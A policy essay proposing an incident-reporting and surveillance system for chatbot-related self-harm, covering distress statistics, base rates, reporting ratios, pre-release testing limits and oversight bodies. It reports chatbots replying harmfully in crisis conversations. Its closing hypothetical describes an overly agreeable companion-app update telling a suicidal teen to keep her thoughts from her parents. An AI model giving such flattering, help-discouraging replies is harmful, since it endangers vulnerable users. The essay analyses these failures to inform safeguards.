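Independent tests can check whether a company's safeguards work, but outsiders cannot always interpret the results. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent alert arrived. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests had probably ended too early. Common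 Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. An investigator should be able to settle the dispute by checking OpenAI's logs, but no one outside the company has a right to see them.

### What companies' figures on distress measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users show signs of distress in their conversations with ChatGPT. The table lists these shares. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted them into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

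| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new shares. If the share with suicidal signs had stayed the same, that would have been about 1.35 million people a week.

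These figures come from software that classified what people typed. They do not count injuries or show that the chatbot caused anyone's distress. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 does not give a reliable yearly figure, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

The software also makes mistakes, and when a condition is rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of the flags false. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Suppose 15 in 10,000 users are at risk, and the software catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 24 of the 10,000 users, and about ten of those flags would be false alarms.

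OpenAI estimated that an update reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80 percent. But the clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the count of bad replies depends partly on who rates them.

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* instead reports how often its Claude models responded appropriately in tests, but not what share of users showed signs of distress. Regulators could not use these figures to compare the two companies. They would first have to require companies to use the same definitions and to let someone check the software against a sample of conversations.

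### Why counts alone mislead

A count of incidents can rise because more people use the product, and dividing by a measure of use corrects for this. In the study by Abraham and colleagues, the number of self-driving incidents in the news stayed flat, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall as the cars drove more. The fall was not statistically significant, but without the mileage data the researchers could not have seen even a possible decline.

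For chatbots, companies would have to supply monthly figures for users, conversations and hours of use, broken down by age group and model version. OpenAI released a few such figures in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 percent use the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. The low average doesn't rule out serious harm, because the people at greatest risk may be among the heaviest users. For a chatbot with ten million teenage users, 2 percent would be 200,000 people.

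Even a good denominator is not enough without the base rate. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had a billion users with the same risk as the general population, the number of users who died by suicide each year would be

1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000

even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. That is nearly 250 people a day. Many of them would have used the chatbot in their last week, and some would have told it about their plans. Actual users differ from the world's population in age, income and country, so the true figure could be well above or below 90,000, but it would still be large.

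We therefore cannot conclude from a hundred news stories about users who died that a chatbot raises the suicide rate, or from the small number of such stories that it is safe. If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 1 percent, 900 more or fewer people would die each year, but nobody knows the expected number of deaths accurately enough to notice the difference. If it lowered the risk, nobody could identify the people it saved.

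The base rate matters less in judging whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death. If the chatbot supplied a method and discouraged the user from seeking help, the conversation is strong evidence on its own. But it does not show whether the product does more harm than good overall.

### Comparisons that could reveal an effect

The most convincing comparison is between randomly assigned groups, as in a drug trial. Companies often release an update to some users before others, and they could choose the first group at random.

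Suicides are so rare that researchers would need about 18 million users in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent rise. The largest companies have enough users, but someone would have to match accounts with death records, which raises serious privacy problems. Hospital visits for self-harm are more common, so tracking them would require fewer users, and tracking signs of distress in the conversations would require fewer still. A company could ethically test a change that it expects to make the chatbot safer, but not one that it expects to harm users.

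Without randomly assigned groups, researchers could use chance differences in when an update is released. If it reached one country in March and a similar country in June, a rise in self-harm after each release would suggest that the update contributed, while a rise in both countries in March would suggest some other cause.

Researchers could also check whether a person was more likely to go to the hospital in weeks when he used the chatbot heavily. Comparing him with himself removes the influence of things that stay the same, such as his childhood, but not the influence of a sudden crisis, which might lead him both to use the chatbot more and to hurt himself. Comparing heavy users with light users has the same problem and others, because people who are already lonely may be drawn to companion chatbots.

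A fourth approach is to match patients treated for self-harm with patients of similar age and diagnosis who had not been treated for it, and compare what chatbots had said to each group. This would be comparatively quick and could show which kinds of replies come before injuries.

### The reporting ratio used in drug safety

Drug regulators receive many reports of side effects and often do not know how many people took the drug. They therefore compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) shows whether a given harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product:

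PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

For a chatbot app, a would be the number of self-harm reports and b the number of all other reports. c and d would be the same counts for all other chatbots. Under a common rule, a ratio of at least 2 counts as a signal if it is based on at least three cases and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Suppose an agency has 200 reports about a companion app, 40 of them about self-harm, and 10,000 reports about other chatbots, 500 of them about self-harm. The first row of the table gives the result. The other rows show what happens after news stories prompt people to report older cases.

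| Situation (invented figures) | Self-harm share, the app | Self-harm share, other chatbots | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any publicity | 40 of 200 (20%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 4.0 |
| A story about the app prompts 60 more self-harm reports about it | 100 of 260 (38%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 7.7 |
| A story about a rival instead prompts 1,500 more self-harm reports about the rival | 40 of 200 (20%) | 2,000 of 11,500 (17%) | 1.2 |

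The app is equally dangerous in all three rows, but publicity about it nearly doubles its ratio, and publicity about a rival makes the signal disappear. An analyst can partly correct for this by recording when each event happened as well as when someone reported it, then calculating the ratio without the reports made after the story. Abraham and colleagues tried another correction on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), using the number of Google searches for the term to separate public attention from a real rise in incidents.

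The ratio has two further weaknesses. It rises if customers have few other complaints, so an app that bills correctly could look worse than one that overcharges its customers. And if every chatbot encourages dependence to the same degree, all will have a ratio of about 1. The agency could reduce this second problem by adding other products, such as video games and social media, to the comparison. A high ratio is a reason to investigate a product, but it does not measure how dangerous the product is.

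### What tests before release cannot exclude

If a chatbot has no failures in n test conversations, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applies to drug trials. If a chatbot fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n test conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

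A company that ran 4,000 test conversations about suicide without a failure could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below 0.075 percent, or about one in 1,300. If 1.35 million people a week each had one such conversation, there could still be about 1,000 failures a week. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million test conversations without a failure.

AI models can simulate users, so a company could run three million tests. But the rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conversations, and results can vary with the type of test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, responded appropriately to nearly 99 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk. In conversations with several exchanges, they did so 86 and 78 percent of the time, respectively. Millions of single-message tests would not have revealed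 this weakness.

### Investigators and the records they need

Once there is a signal, investigators have to find out what the product did. Adam's Law will require companies to keep some conversations after a child's death or serious self-harm. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators also need to know how the system had changed since its release, what safeguards it had and who approved them. Investigators would probably also need a copy of the model version involved, so they could rerun a conversation many times and see whether a harmful reply was a fluke or came up, say, one time in ten.

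*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent private auditors check the leading AI companies, with secure access to non-public information. The auditors would have to disclose their financial ties. They would cover risks including addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, and a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Such a review would be more useful than an audit every two years, because a finding can go out of date within days of an update.

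Auditors may hesitate to criticize the companies that pay them, a problem Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Private auditors also should not have the power to demand a named person's conversations. That power should belong to a public investigator, who would need consent from the user or the family, or a court order.

### Thresholds that oblige someone to act

More reports would not necessarily have helped in the Rock 'n Play case, because nothing obliged anyone to examine them. A system for consumer AI could set thresholds such as these:

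- If a company learns that a user died or needed hospital treatment for self-harm within 30 days of discussing it with the chatbot, it reports the case within five days.
- If three similar reports about one product arrive within 90 days, even reports of near misses, the company supplies usage figures and relevant test results within ten days.
- If a product's reporting ratio reaches 2, an analyst reviews the reports behind it.

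The agency would end each review by a fixed date and publish its decision to close the matter, keep watching or require a change. The deadline is more important than the exact numbers, which the agency could adjust as it learned which reports were useful.

Crossing a threshold should require a decision but not determine its outcome. Abraham and colleagues tried to sort AI risks automatically into phases, from rare to widespread, each with its own set of government responses. For self-driving cars, the phases based on the news-based data matched those based on the state's collision records in only 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. They concluded that expert panels should make the final judgment, using the statistics as one input.

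### Rival designs

Proposals for AI incident reporting differ mainly on who must report, what they must report and who may read the reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom requested, recommended mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. This combination seems right, because people often ignore mandatory rules and a user's complaint can expose a company that has kept quiet. As evidence of poor compliance, the report cites the duty to report reactions to vaccines.

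Bommasani and colleagues would start with a narrow set of harms and widen it later, because too many weak reports can hide the important ones. For automated driving, NHTSA started broadly and later dropped the least useful reports. For chatbots, the best choice may be to require companies to report only deaths and hospital treatment, whether or not they think their product was to blame. Reporting of near misses could be voluntary.

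The California report suggests exempting developers from some mandatory reporting if they test their models sufficiently before release and publish a summary. This would encourage testing, but it would weaken the surveillance system because, by the rule of three, even thorough tests leave room for many failures among millions of users. Testing and reporting find different problems, so testing should not excuse a company from reporting.

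Aviation is the usual model for reporting near misses. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, recommends the European Union's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reports, avoid punishing the people who file them, and require the removal of identifying details. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI. Pilots who report near collisions benefit from safer skies, but an engineer who reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in testing may gain nothing and risk her job, so she would need legal protection from retaliation as well as confidentiality.

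*Beyond Predictable Paths* also proposes leaving narrative text out of standard reports and using broad categories, so that nobody could identify the people involved. That is sensible for published data, but in NEISS the coders' narratives are the part most likely to reveal a hazard that has no code yet. The agency could keep the narratives for its own investigators and publish only the categories.

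The same paper would give courts and researchers more detail than the public. However access is tiered, the product's name should not stay secret as long as the Rock 'n Play's did. A better rule than Section 6(b) would protect the person who reports and require the product's name to be published after a short, fixed period.

### Who should run it

NASA runs the confidential reporting system for American aviation on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots do not have to report their own mistakes to the agency that can punish them. No existing American agency is an obvious choice to run a similar system for chatbots. The CPSC collects injury data, but its acting chairman says that psychological harm is outside its authority. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from AI companies but is not a health agency. The CDC has the medical expertise, but it has lost staff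 and money and does not regulate companies.

A small independent office could collect all the reports and pass each to a regulator that can act on it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly want reports to go to agencies with the relevant authority and expertise. The office would need a legal duty to combine the reports and publish the results. In Europe, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), serious incident reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public.

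An office can also exist without doing much work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates governments on AI safety, tests whether a reporting channel exists, whether it covers near misses, and whether officials have published records of specific incidents they received or handled since 2024. The third test is the most demanding, because a government can pass the other two without anyone having read a report.

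### Objections

**Privacy.** People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and some would stop if they thought a government might read them. The dispute over NEISS-R shows that an agency can quickly lose trust by asking for names it does not clearly need. Most of the system could work without names. Companies could count signs of distress on their own servers and send only totals. Anthropic has used a privacy-preserving tool called Clio to study emotional conversations with Claude. Investigators would read full conversations only in a small number of serious cases. Some risk would remain because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, people can sometimes work out who is behind an anonymous record.

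People can submit false or exaggerated reports about a chatbot, and AI makes false ones easy to write. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could flood a reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents. One defense would be to let users attach a code from the conversation, which the company would have to match with its records. This would eliminate most invented reports, though not exaggerated ones. Analysts would also read reports of deaths and hospital treatment first, so that a flood of minor complaints would delay serious cases less.

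A company may fear that its report will be used against it in lawsuits. The law could state that a report is not an admission of fault, as the EU's code of practice does, and could bar the report itself from being used as evidence. It could also reduce government penalties for companies that report promptly. But it should not protect a company from suits by the people it injured, or let it hide the underlying conversations and test results. Companies would still have some reason to stay silent, so the system needs penalties for failing to report and other sources of information that can reveal when a company hasn't reported.

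**Cost.** Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal system for reporting cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far greater. A system for consumer AI could be much smaller. If an office spent two hours on each of 20,000 reports a year and 100 hours on each of 500 investigations, it would need 90,000 hours of work, or about 50 full-time staff. At $200,000 per person, including overhead, the office would cost $10 million a year, which is about one cent per user for a chatbot with a billion users. Companies could pay for it through a fee based on their number of users, so small companies would owe very little. Companies would also have their own costs, mostly for preserving records and producing usage figures.

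### From first report to product change

Suppose the developer of a companion app with 20 million users releases an update that makes the chatbot more agreeable. A random half of the users get the update on day 1.

On day 9 a crisis line worker reports that a 16-year-old caller had told the app she was thinking of suicide and did not want her parents to know. The app had replied that her privacy came first. She called the crisis line anyway and is safe. An analyst records a near miss and leaves open the product's role in any harm. On day 15 an independent tester reports a similar reply, and on day 20 a father sends in another that he found on his son's phone.

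No one is known to have been hurt, but three similar reports have arrived within 90 days, so the developer must supply figures. If OpenAI's estimate of the share for ChatGPT applies here, about 30,000 of the app's users show suicidal signs in a given week, 15,000 on the old version and 15,000 on the new one. The developer searches their conversations for replies that support hiding suicidal thoughts. On day 30, it reports that 30 people received such replies from the old version and 120 from the new one. Chance is very unlikely to explain a fourfold difference between random groups of that size.

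With the father's consent, an investigator reads his son's conversation and reruns it 200 times on each version. The old version gives the bad reply twice and the new one 11 times. The developer's records show it had tested the update on single messages but not on long conversations. If the two versions had produced similar numbers, the office would have closed the review and kept the reports on file.

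On day 34 the developer returns everyone to the old version, which takes a few hours. It then retrains the model, adds long conversations to its tests and releases the corrected update to a random tenth of users on day 60. After two weeks, such replies are rarer than they were before the first update, and the developer releases the new version to everyone. The office publishes its findings, naming the app, and asks hospitals to check whether any young patients treated for self-harm since day 1 had been using it.
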